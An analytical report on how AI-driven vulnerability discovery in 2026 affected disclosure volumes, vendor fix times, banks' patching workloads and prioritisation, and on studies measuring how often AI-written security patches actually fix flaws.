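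Mosk also checked the next step, in which the Linux distributions Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE pass fixes on to their users. The median time from the publication of a Glasswing firm's flaw to the distributions' fix stayed at one day. The share fixed within 90 days may have fallen slightly from its earlier 83%, but the data rule out a drop of more than about 11 percentage points. Distributions often receive a patch before the public does, so their work often takes longer than the measured time. Still, the steady median suggests that they kept up with the larger number of flaws.

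### What attackers and outside researchers did

Publishing more flaws could have helped attackers by giving them more to choose from. Mosk looked at how many of the flaws attackers were known to have used. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share, a drop of about two-thirds from its earlier level of 1.4%. Most of the decline was in zero-days, flaws already under attack when the firm disclosed them.

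Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. Before the launch, the firms published about 340 flaws a month, so attackers exploited 1.9% of them. If the firms publish 570 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1%, although users face as many attacks as before. Mosk calls this dilution and concludes that attackers were not using the additional flaws.

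The numbers are small, so the study can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. It also covers only the first months after publication. Mosk thinks finding flaws early could prevent later attacks, but this would take longer to see, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before Glasswing began. In the comparison with large firms outside China, public demonstration exploits grew about as fast as disclosures, so attackers targeting unpatched machines have many to work from.

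Outside researchers who used to search these firms' code shifted toward other vendors' products. Mosk followed 7,237 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. Relative to their earlier output, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products after the launch than researchers who had not worked on them at all. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other vendors outside China. Researchers were just as likely as before to be active in a given month. Part of the drop in reports to Glasswing firms began before the launch, so Mythos may not explain all of it.

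Outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled even as these experienced researchers were leaving, because newcomers, people without any credit in 2024, reported about four times as many flaws as before. Mosk sees the experienced researchers' move as a benefit to other software. It probably is, but the vendors they move to also have to check and fix what they report, and some of these vendors have far fewer engineers than Google or Microsoft.

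### Fix times across the industry

Lbath and colleagues examined public records for all vendors, not only those with early access. CVE records doubled in 2026, and the increase sped up during the year, with monthly new records rising from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Six organisations that issue records accounted for two-thirds of the increase over 2025: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

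Records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold, while records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programs, rose 1.6-fold. In earlier years, third-party records had grown faster. Lbath and colleagues see this reversal as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. The share of flaws rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026.

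Despite this growth, the yearly median fix time in their Zero Day Initiative sample stayed between 96 and 119 days. This is not fully independent support for Mosk's result, because both studies use records from the same program. None of the reports in the sample credits an AI system, so the sample can show whether the surge of AI findings delayed other work, but not how quickly vendors fix the AI findings themselves.

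The median for the latest quarter, 148 days, is the highest in the series and longer than the 120 days that the Zero Day Initiative allows. It is based on only six weeks of data and may be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if vendors had begun to fall behind in the autumn. Mosk's fix-time test could not have detected such a slowdown because it only covers reports made up to June.

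Chrome's public bug tracker shows that Google fixed reports from outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. These reports may be quicker to fix because they include a working test case or describe more serious flaws. But many are recent, so the median may not yet include the slowest fixes.

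Google's own post gives a much lower figure of one to two days for sorting, fixing, testing and releasing. That figure probably refers to urgent flaws or to hours of actual work, since the same post says that ordinary fixes typically take weeks to get from Chrome's main code to most users.

### Fix rates by route

Lbath and colleagues also compared nine cases by how many reports led to a fix, and grouped the cases by how the finder reaches the people responsible for the code.

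OSS-Fuzz is part of the routine of the projects that use it. Some other programs, including Project Zero, Google's AI agent Big Sleep and the bug-finding system FuzzingBrain, send a limited number of carefully chosen reports. The rest send reports in bulk, including syzbot, which automatically tests the Linux kernel; XBOW, an AI agent that reports flaws through HackerOne; and OpenAI's Patch the Planet.

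| Program | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days (2021) | Part of the project's routine | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero (2019 to 2021) | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep (October 2026) | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain (February 2026) | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days (2019 to 2023) | Bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
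| Patch the Planet (November 2026) | Bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm (November 2026) | Bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly (November 2026) | Bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW (June 2025) | Bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

In curated programs, 58 to 94% of reports led to a fix, compared with 5 to 26% in bulk programs. Low fix rates also occur without AI, since syzbot's 26% comes from years before language models found many bugs.

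It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that sending the same reports in smaller batches would raise the fix rate from 25% to 90%. The programs differ in many ways besides the route:

- Some bulk reports need no fix. The organisations that XBOW reported to had closed 886 of its 1,060 reports and judged 72% of those to be genuine.
- Curated programs look for serious flaws, and maintainers tend to fix those first.
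- Project Zero mostly reports to companies with paid security staff, and it sets deadlines. Projects on OSS-Fuzz have chosen to join and have set up their software for testing.
- The counts cover different periods. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot count fixes within 90 days, while the other programs count all fixes up to a certain date, when some reports may have been only days old.

Lbath and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference to the route alone. They conclude that AI discovery seems to help most when the people who run it can also make the fix, though they label this a deduction. Mozilla's and Google's experience fits this well. But such companies also have more money and staff than most open-source projects, and nobody has yet separated the effect of owning the code from that of having enough people to fix it.

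### How a steady pace can hide a backlog

Anthropic reported in May that its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software in a month. Mosk's main estimate implies that the 13 firms together published only about 470 extra flaws a month, of all severities. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months.

The comparison is rough, and several corrections would make the backlog smaller. In raw numbers, the 13 firms published about 1,100 more flaws a month than before, which would shorten the 21 months to nine. The 10,000 also includes flaws found by partners outside Mosk's group, such as Cloudflare. Not every fix gets its own CVE record, either. Mozilla put hundreds of bugs into three records, and a company that repairs a flaw on its own servers may publish nothing, since its customers have nothing to install.

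Other differences suggest a larger backlog. The 10,000 figure excludes medium- and low-severity findings and covers only the first month, and the partners could keep scanning after that. Nobody outside the companies knows how many flaws remain open. Mosk accepts that fixing capacity may be the bottleneck for flaws that firms have not yet disclosed.

Fix times can stay the same while a backlog builds up. Suppose a vendor normally finds and fixes 100 flaws a month and takes 50 days to fix each one. An AI scan then finds 1,000 more in one month. The vendor hires people and automates testing until it can fix 300 a month. It first fixes flaws reported by outsiders and the most dangerous ones from the scan. Each flaw it works on still takes 50 days, while the rest wait.

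The public sees three times as many fixes at the same speed as before, but at the end of the first month the vendor still has 800 additional flaws to fix. Without further scans, clearing them will take four more months. If the vendor scans every month and finds another 1,000 flaws each time, it will never catch up, though its published fix times might still look normal.

The public record may not show how long these flaws waited for a fix, even after the vendor has fixed the last of them. Mosk measured the time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing it, and the median for Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22. This makes it unlikely that the firms were just releasing old reports they had held back. But if a company finds a flaw in May, reserves an identifier only when the fix is ready in September and publishes it a week later, the record will show a gap of one week.

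Keeping these flaws secret protects users only until someone else finds them. Outsiders had no access to Mythos, but they tripled their reports to the Glasswing firms in the same months. Some of the flaws they reported may already have been in the firms' own queues, and attackers can search the same software.

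## Bank of America and the work of installing patches

A software flaw stays on a computer until someone installs the fix. The record numbers of fixes from Microsoft, Google and other vendors have therefore created work for their customers, each of whom has to install them separately.

In 2017, Equifax, a US credit agency, failed to install a patch it knew about. Attackers used the flaw, which was in a website-building tool called Apache Struts, and began taking data about two months after the patch came out. They got records on more than 145 million people. According to a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, Equifax had circulated a warning, but its mailing list was out of date, so the people responsible for the patch never received it. A scan a week later failed to find the vulnerable system. Equifax had enough time to install the patch, but no reliable record of which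 computers needed it and who looked after them.

### What installation takes

Suppose a bank lets customers deposit cheques by photographing them, and its servers use Pixread to process the photographs. Pixread's maintainers have just released the version that removes the overflow.

Someone at the bank first has to know that it uses Pixread. A list of installed programs may not include the library, because the bank's developers built it into their own cheque program years ago. A document scanner from an outside supplier contains a second copy. Some companies ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, so they can check for such copies. The bank can replace its own copy of Pixread, but it has to wait for the supplier to release an update for the scanner.

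The security team then decides how urgent the patch is compared with everything else on its list. If it is urgent, engineers install the new version on a copy of the cheque system and run a few thousand old photographs through it. If the test shows that the new Pixread rejects a format that older phones still send, the engineers have to change the cheque program too, or ask Pixread's maintainers for help.

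Replacing the library on the real servers means restarting them, so the engineers need a maintenance window, an agreed period when the system may be unavailable. Customers deposit cheques all day and the bank processes them overnight, so the window may be only a few hours on a Sunday morning. Many companies also forbid most changes at busy times, such as the end of the financial year. In a large company, a change advisory board usually has to approve the work. It checks whether the change clashes with another and who will be on call if something breaks.

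The engineers also need a way to undo the change, known as a rollback. Often they can keep the old version and switch back to it. But if the new version has already converted stored data to a different format, the old one may not be able to read it. A rollback also restores the flaw. After the installation, someone has to check that every server runs the new version, including the spare ones that were switched off on Sunday.

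While it waits, the bank could block very large images before they reach Pixread. This workaround reduces the danger within hours, but engineers have to test it too, and somebody has to remember to remove it.

### A thousand extra people

Bank of America was one of several large banks reportedly experimenting with Claude Mythos in April 2026, according to American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*. A month later, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that banks with access to the model were hurrying to fix the vulnerabilities it had found. In July, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, described "a big change in the amount of work" and in how fast banks would have to do it, according to Bloomberg's *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026).

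The bank had already brought in 1,000 outside contractors in the second quarter, in addition to 3,000 existing technology staff, according to CBINEWS's *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press. Moynihan told CNBC on 14 October that he had feared the bank could not deal quickly enough with everything Mythos had found. The contractors were still at the bank in October, but he does not expect to need them in the long run.

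*Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) describes the consultants' job as working through patches and other fixes for flaws found by Mythos and other AI models. That could include installing vendors' patches and repairing programs the bank wrote itself, which take different skills. Unlike the firms that check findings for Anthropic, these consultants work on the affected organisation's own systems.

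The cost of the patching is hard to determine. Moynihan gave a figure of more than $200 million, but CBINEWS points out that it also includes work on the bank's controls against money laundering, over which US authorities had fined the bank $1.21 billion the day before. He did not say how much went to each. Kobie puts the spending in the latest quarter. Hiring 1,000 contractors for 40 hours a week over 13 weeks, at an assumed $150 an hour, would cost $78 million. If the spending does belong to one quarter, a large part of it probably went to other things, so it would be wrong to give $200 million as the cost of patching.

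The headcount of outside contractors could also be confused with that of another group. Azhar, Basil and Schroeder (2026), in *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work*, report for Reuters that Moynihan told analysts the same day that the bank had moved 1,000 people from other units to fix the money-laundering problems. These are probably different people, since staff moved from other units are not outside contractors, but the numbers match and the cost is combined.

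Moynihan expects the cost to fall over time. He also said that the bank's engineering teams had become about 10% more efficient, but that figure covers technology work in general and doesn't measure how fast the bank patches. The other reported figures cover only staffing and spending. Judging the results would require the number of flaws still open, or the usual time between a fix's release and its installation, before and after the contractors arrived.

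### Why a third more staff can help a lot, for a while

Adding 1,000 people to 3,000 raises total capacity by a third at most, and by less at first, because newcomers need access to the systems and someone to explain them. But people fix a one-off backlog of flaws from AI scans with the capacity left over after routine work, and that can grow by more than a third.

Suppose each person can deal with one flaw a month, 2,500 new flaws arrive every month, and a scan has added a backlog of 12,000. The 3,000 regular staff can deal with 500 more flaws a month than arrive, so they would need 24 months to clear the backlog. Adding 1,000 contractors, a third more people, would raise the spare capacity to 1,500 a month and cut the time by two-thirds, to eight months.

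The contractors can then leave, but only if the flow of new flaws has stayed at 2,500 a month. If better models raise it to 4,000, the enlarged team can only keep up, so the backlog never shrinks, and it would grow by 1,000 flaws a month if the contractors left. Moynihan's plan to manage without them depends on Mythos having mainly uncovered old flaws that the bank has to fix once. That is plausible for code that rarely changes, but the bank's suppliers are scanning their products too and will keep releasing fixes.

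### Suppliers and approvals

FIS, whose software many banks use, is one of those suppliers. Wong (2026), in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*, reports that the company is more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, had warned about banks' dependence on suppliers in the spring. According to American Banker, he considered the banks themselves rather well protected, but not necessarily everything they rely on.

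Monthly patches shorten the time a finished fix waits for release but give customers more releases to install. If a bank's 20 suppliers each go from quarterly to monthly releases, the bank's installations rise from 80 a year to 240. If testing and installing one release takes 40 hours of staff time, the yearly total grows from 3,200 hours to 9,600, or from less than two full-time jobs to about five. One release can contain fixes for many flaws, so Microsoft's 1,400 fixes in October did not require 1,400 separate installations on each computer. The work therefore depends more on the number of releases and affected systems than on the number of CVE records.

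Approvals can delay patches even when a bank has enough engineers. Kosli, which sells software for managing such approvals and has Deutsche Bank as an investor, quotes an unnamed technology executive at a large bank. The executive's department maintains well over a hundred development tools and has to patch each one and keep it compliant with the bank's rules. The executive doesn't think finding flaws is the bottleneck, because the teams already have thousands of known flaws to fix.

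Kosli asks whether any company has a plan to expand its change advisory board tenfold. A board that meets for two hours a week and spends ten minutes on each change can approve 12 changes a week. Approving 120 would take 20 hours. The usual solution is to approve a type of routine change once, provided each change passes set tests, and to keep meetings for unusual cases. Kosli has an interest in recommending this, and the executive's account is anonymous, but the arithmetic holds for any committee that reviews changes one by one.

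### Choosing what to patch first

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck, and that share has barely changed while the number recorded has more than doubled. If 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in a year, about 1,400 would be exploited, and most organisations use only some of the affected products. So a company doesn't need to install every patch at once, provided it can tell which ones matter.

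A hypothetical company with 10,000 open flaws illustrates the difficulty, because attackers will use 1.4% of them, or 140. The company could choose which flaws to patch by severity, or by evidence that attackers are using a flaw and can reach the affected system. The table assumes that 56% of the flaws are high or critical, as Lbath and colleagues found for records from July to October 2026. The other figures are made up.

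| What the company patches first | Flaws to patch | Exploited flaws among them | Exploited flaws left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 140 | 0 |
| High and critical flaws | 5,600 | 120 | 20 |
| Flaws with signs of exploitation, on systems that outsiders can reach | 500 | 100 | 40 |

Under the severity rule, the staff patch about 47 flaws to fix one that attackers will use, compared with only five under the narrower rule. But the narrower rule leaves 40 dangerous flaws for later, so the company still has to work through the remaining flaws at an ordinary pace.

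CISA publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a free public list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA adds a flaw only after someone has detected an attack, which is too late for the first victims. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by FIRST, an association of security response teams, is meant to give earlier warning by estimating the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Neither source shows whether a company runs the affected program on its public website or on a machine in a locked room. Only people who know the company's systems can add that information, and they need an accurate inventory to do so.

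The executive quoted by Kosli worries that attackers can combine low-severity flaws into a serious attack, which Mythos has shown AI can do automatically. A team that looks at flaws one at a time and always postpones the minor ones will leave such combinations in place. The 1.4% figure also includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, and most of the attackers it covers did not have models as capable as Mythos.

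Many organisations fail to patch even a short list of vulnerabilities known to be dangerous. Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on data breaches, found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Full remediation is a strict standard, since an organisation that patches 990 of 1,000 affected machines has not met it, but attackers may need only one of the remaining ten. Someone else had already done much of the work of deciding which flaws to prioritise, so the low figure suggests that organisations mainly lacked the capacity to find affected machines and install patches. The figure predates the 2026 surge in vulnerabilities found by AI.

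### Less data for the choice

The National Vulnerability Database adds details to vulnerability records, and the lists of affected products matter most for installing patches. A company's scanning software compares these lists with the company's inventory, so it may not flag a vulnerability if the list is missing.

NIST's decision in April to analyse only priority records was hard to avoid. At the record pace they set in 2025, its analysts would have covered 39% of the records that appeared in the first ten months of 2026. In October, new records arrived almost five times as fast as analysts had processed them in 2025.

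Other organisations can fill part of the gap. Vendors know best which versions of their products contain a flaw, and many publish that information themselves. Other companies sell the same kind of data through commercial databases. But some vendors rate flaws more strictly than others, and small projects may provide only a short description. A large bank can pay for better data and for analysts to check it, whereas a town council or a small hospital is more likely to depend on free data.

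### Patching fast and testing well

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). That week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. So many failures in one week made people suspect AI. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and that Microsoft had ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

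The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. This is one official's explanation for one of the five failures, and it isn't evidence that patching caused the other four. Large systems also fail for ordinary reasons, and several can fail in the same week by chance.

The explanation is still believable, because every patch changes a working system. Even if patches are as reliable as before, installing more of them causes more faults. Suppose each change has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage, independently of the others. An organisation that makes 100 changes a month has a 9.5% chance of at least one outage that month. With 1,000 changes, the chance is 63%. If staff shorten their tests to keep up, the risk per change also rises.

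Testing longer lowers this risk but leaves the flaw open, and a rough calculation can show which danger is greater:

cost of waiting = days of testing × daily chance of a break-in × damage from a break-in

benefit of testing = reduction in the chance of an outage × damage from an outage

Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage if the bank installs it at once, and five days of testing would reduce that chance to 0.5%. Testing would then save an expected $150,000. If a break-in would cost $50 million, and attackers are already using the flaw with a 0.1% chance of breaking in each day, waiting five days has an expected cost of $250,000, and the bank should install the patch immediately. If the chance is 0.01% a day, waiting costs $25,000 and the bank should test first. The expected saving from testing equals the expected cost of waiting when the chance of a break-in is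 0.06% a day.

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the calculation shows why a single deadline for all patches works badly. CISA's three-day limit for federal agencies applies only to the most dangerous flaws, where waiting is likely to do the most harm. For most other flaws, rushing a patch could do more harm than the flaw. If attackers can use AI to turn a published patch into an exploit within hours, the daily chance of a break-in rises sooner.

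Organisations can avoid part of the dilemma by installing a patch in stages. They might start with 5% of their machines, watch for a day and then continue, so that a bad patch breaks only a few machines. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its customers all at once in July 2024, and by Microsoft's estimate it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Staging works well for laptops and for websites that run on many identical servers, but a bank's central ledger may run as a single system that can't be patched in stages. Its engineers have to find problems beforehand by testing the patch on a realistic copy, with help from colleagues who know how the ledger is supposed to behave.

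## Patches written by AI: how many hold up

AI systems that find flaws can also write fixes. If people could rely on those fixes, models might do some of the work that maintainers and bank engineers have no time for. Published success rates range from 26% to more than 99%, largely because they measure different things.

### A patch that passes its tests and still fails

A correct patch removes the cause of the flaw, closes every known route to it and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged. Tests usually check less than this. A proof of vulnerability triggers the flaw by one route, and a project's own tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test.

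Pixread, the invented image library, has an overflow when it multiplies an image's width by its height. For the reported attack file, which is 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high, the result is only 65,536. Suppose a model writes patch A, which rejects any file where this result is smaller than the height, since that is impossible for a real image. The attack stops working, family photographs still open, and all of Pixread's tests pass.

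An attacker then sends a file 65,536 pixels wide and 98,304 high. The computed product is 2,147,483,648, far more than the height, so patch A accepts the file and Pixread writes more than four billion excess bytes. Patch B, which refuses any image with a side longer than 20,000 pixels, would have stopped this, but it also stops astronomers from opening a 60,000 by 60,000 pixel telescope image that Pixread used to handle correctly. A correct patch checks, in both functions that contain the multiplication, whether the true product fits the number format.

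| File (pixels) | Patch A | Patch B | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 × 65,537, the reported attack | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 65,536 × 98,304, a new attack | Gets through | Blocked | Blocked |
| 60,000 × 60,000, a telescope image | Opens | Refused | Opens |

If Pixread's tests include only the reported attack and some ordinary photographs, all three patches pass.

### 1Password's test on six hard cases

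In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study whose acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". For the study, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two AI models write thousands of patches for six vulnerabilities in open-source software. The vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

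The researchers chose six difficult cases. The flaws had an average severity score of 9.1, and each official fix changed several files, functions or paths through the code. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that older flaws make models look better than they are, because their training data may already contain the solutions.

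The models were ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at their default settings for how long to reason. They worked in three ways. In one, the model wrote a single patch without any further attempts. In another, it could revise the patch with the help of a program that tested for the flaw, and in the third it explored the code freely. Nine prompts for each vulnerability varied in style, detail and accuracy, and some named the wrong cause or recommended the wrong fix. With 20 attempts for each combination, the total was

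2 models × 6 vulnerabilities × 3 ways of working × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches

The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model searched for the official fix. The results for the other 6,080 attempts combine figures from 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) and TechRadar's *Shock horror*.

| Outcome | Share of patches |
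|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open | 49.3% |
| Closed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

In the most common failure, which resembled patch A, models focused on the route the example attack used and overlooked similar code elsewhere in the program. Other patches, like patch B, rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. Some replaced a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones, which is weaker because an attacker only has to think of an input the list omits.

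Over a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile: they blocked the way to the dangerous code but left it in place. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to a component that could run it as code. Both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the input, but someone may later find an input that gets past this filter. A proper fix would replace the component with a restricted one. 1Password doesn't count fragile patches as robust fixes, which make up only 17% of all patches.

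When the models were given correct information about the cause and the fix, 31% of their patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information was wrong. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports higher success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance and 50.4% with none, but also 15.2% with wrong guidance. The higher rates probably include patches that closed the flaw but changed other behaviour. Oddly, both measures are about 15% for wrong guidance, though the looser one should be higher. Still, the models clearly did much worse with a wrong hint than with no hint, and they often followed it even when the program's output contradicted it. Someone who triages a flaw and is unsure of its cause would do better not to guess in the instructions.

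More detailed prompts raised the fix rate from 51.8% to 76.3%, according to Underhill, but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

Each attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including the automatic tests. At a 26% success rate, a clean patch costs about $8 to $11 in computing, but someone still has to work out which of roughly four patches is clean.

### How far to trust the 26%

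The two models also graded the patches. Each patch got one grade from the model that wrote it, with no memory of writing it, and one from the other model, and the study averaged the two. The paper reports that these automated grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time, a figure highlighted in a hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). The post's charge of disinformation goes too far, because the paper discloses the problems the post relies on. But because the automated grades so often differed from human review, the true share of clean patches could be well above or below 26%.

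Some grading errors made the patches look better than they were. The graders compared patches for the Linux flaw with the kernel maintainers' official fix, which contained a small bug that the maintainers corrected in their next change. The models repeated this bug in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it only 24 times. If the other 224 count as new vulnerabilities, the share of patches that added one rises from 4.5% to about 8%.

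Other features of the study made the models look worse. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which objected that some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that the models never ran at their highest reasoning setting. By the firm's count, 86% of patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the example attack. Trail of Bits acknowledges that this measure of success is too generous, and patch A would also pass it.

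Trail of Bits has a stake in the dispute because it is OpenAI's partner in the Patch the Planet program, and the FLAWED paper criticises two patches from that program. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that the paper's three authors used to work at Trail of Bits, as did Hussain. Hussain complains that the paper ignored earlier academic work and called a reading by three industry colleagues "peer review". 1Password released all the patches so others could check them, and it has since accepted that its constraints may have limited what the models could do.

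The study's findings are best read as applying to hard flaws, mixed instructions and models from the spring of 2026. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study did not test Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol, which their developers describe as much stronger at security work. Newer models have come out since.

Tests on a broader range of flaws give higher rates. PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks in the programming languages C and C++, checks that a patch fixes the flaw itself and leaves the program working. Wheeler reports that AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best one solved 59% of the tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any system. Lbath and colleagues cite another benchmark of real vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81 to 84%. GPT-5.5 is the model behind ChatGPT 5.5, so one model's score can change by tens of percentage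 points depending on which cases are chosen and how strictly the patches are checked.

FLAWED did not test human programmers on the same six flaws, so it can't show whether they would have done better. People make the same kinds of mistakes. In the older study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% were incomplete, though that sample was much broader than six hard cases. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes a flaw recorded in 2018 whose first patch added a faulty check on device names. The check created a new vulnerability, which needed a second patch. *DRISHTI* (Ramachandran, Csikor and Divakaran, 2026), an audit of software for 5G phone networks, found a released patch that stopped the original crash but also included an extra safety check that never ran because of coding errors.

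### From a competition to real software

Early attempts at AI patching did much worse. Meta (2025) cites a Google project in which language models fixed 15% of the crashes that automatic testing had found.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Systems built by seven teams searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. According to Ramachandran and colleagues, the systems found 86% of the flaws across 63 challenges and patched 68% of those, at an average cost of $152 a task.

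The 68% is more likely to be a share of all the planted flaws than of the flaws found. If each of the 63 challenges contained one flaw, the systems found 54 of them, or 86%. No whole number of patches out of 54 rounds to 68%, but 43 out of 63 does. The systems would then have patched about 80% of the flaws they found. This was a strong result for 2025, but the organisers knew where the planted flaws were, which makes patches much easier to judge than in ordinary software.

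Companies have since used AI to patch real software, and three of them have published results. Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. It tests whether each patch removes the cause of the vulnerability and whether it breaks anything else, and forwards only those that succeed. All 72 fixes went into the projects' code, so people outside Google were willing to adopt them. But the count doesn't include how many patches CodeMender wrote or how many maintainers turned down, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

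Anthropic counted over 2,100 vulnerabilities that customers patched in three weeks with Claude Security, which used the model Claude Opus 4.7. The count is limited evidence of the quality of the AI's patches. The tool can suggest fixes, but customers decide what goes into their code and may have rewritten the suggestions or rejected many others. Anthropic did not say how severe the flaws were or whether anyone retested the patches.

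OpenAI's Defense Factory, which finds and fixes flaws for selected partners, has the most impressive rate, with only 0.53% of its delivered fixes, or about one in 190, rolled back. Lbath and colleagues rate its patches as correct about as often as an expert's, and its automatic checking just as highly.

### Why few rollbacks don't prove that patches are correct

People usually roll back a patch because something has stopped working. At Pixread, astronomers would complain about patch B within days, and the maintainers would probably undo it. Nobody would complain about patch A, because images open as before, the reported attack fails, and the remaining hole causes no trouble until someone exploits it.

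The rollback rate can miss incomplete fixes. If the Defense Factory delivered 1,000 fixes and its partners undid five, the rate would be 0.5%, even if another 70 left their flaws partly open, matching the 7% found in the study of older fixes. Engineers who discover an incomplete fix will usually add a second patch and keep the first, so the discovery may not lead to a rollback. The rate can also overstate failures, because a team may undo a sound patch for an unrelated reason, such as slower performance.

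The 0.53% figure is still useful evidence that the fixes rarely break the partners' software, which is what engineers who install patches worry about most, but it is weak evidence that the flaws are gone. To confirm that they are, an independent team would have to take a random sample of the fixes and try to attack the patched programs. Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence on automatic patch checking comes from the developers themselves, and they call remediation the least measured part of their review.

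FLAWED and the production figures may both be right. FLAWED counted every attempt, but a pipeline that discards weak patches before anyone sees them can deliver good ones even if most of its attempts fail. FLAWED also tested only hard flaws, and a company can leave the hardest ones to its engineers.

### Checking as the next limit

A model can write a patch in minutes for a few dollars, so writing time no longer limits the number of patches. Someone still has to decide which ones are safe to use. Anthropic told 1Password that writing patches has outpaced verifying them, and that experts in the software should remain the final reviewers for now.

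The FLAWED paper argues that judging a patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. To see what is wrong with patch A, a reviewer has to know about the number format, think of other dimensions and remember the second function. A reviewer who knows all that could have written the correct patch. But Wheeler points out that many flaws can be fixed by changing one line or a few neighbouring lines, and that AI is especially good at these fixes. Such small changes can be quick to review.

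Running a program's tests does not replace expert judgement of a patch. Ramachandran and colleagues describe an experiment with 178 vulnerabilities in which patches from the research system Kumushi and from OpenAI's Codex passed three automatic checks at about the same rate. But expert reviewers preferred Kumushi's patches 63.6% of the time, because many of Codex's treated only the symptom. Pogorelec (2026) also reports, in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, that benchmark scores often do not distinguish stopping a crash from fixing the bug.

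Researchers are building stricter checks. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI system tries to break each patch with new attacks on the same flaw. In 41% of runs, a patch that had blocked the original attack failed against a later one. A system that tested only the original attack would have accepted these patches. *EviRepair* (2026) adds a list of legitimate inputs that must still work after the patch, which would have caught patch B. Incomplete repairs that pass the tests are still hard to catch. According to *ContraFix* (2026), finding them requires searching related functions that handle the same data.

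A model can also read a patch and judge whether it is good. Lbath and colleagues report that, on one benchmark of real fixes, such a judge agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. How useful this is depends on what share of the patches are good.

Suppose the judge is right 85% of the time about both good and bad patches, and it reviews 100 patches, of which 26 are good. It accepts about 22 of the good ones and 11 of the 74 bad ones, so a third of the patches it accepts are wrong. If 90 of the 100 are good, it accepts about 77 good patches and one or two bad ones, so only 2% of those it accepts are wrong. Relying on the same judge is therefore riskier for hard flaws, where fewer of the patches are good.

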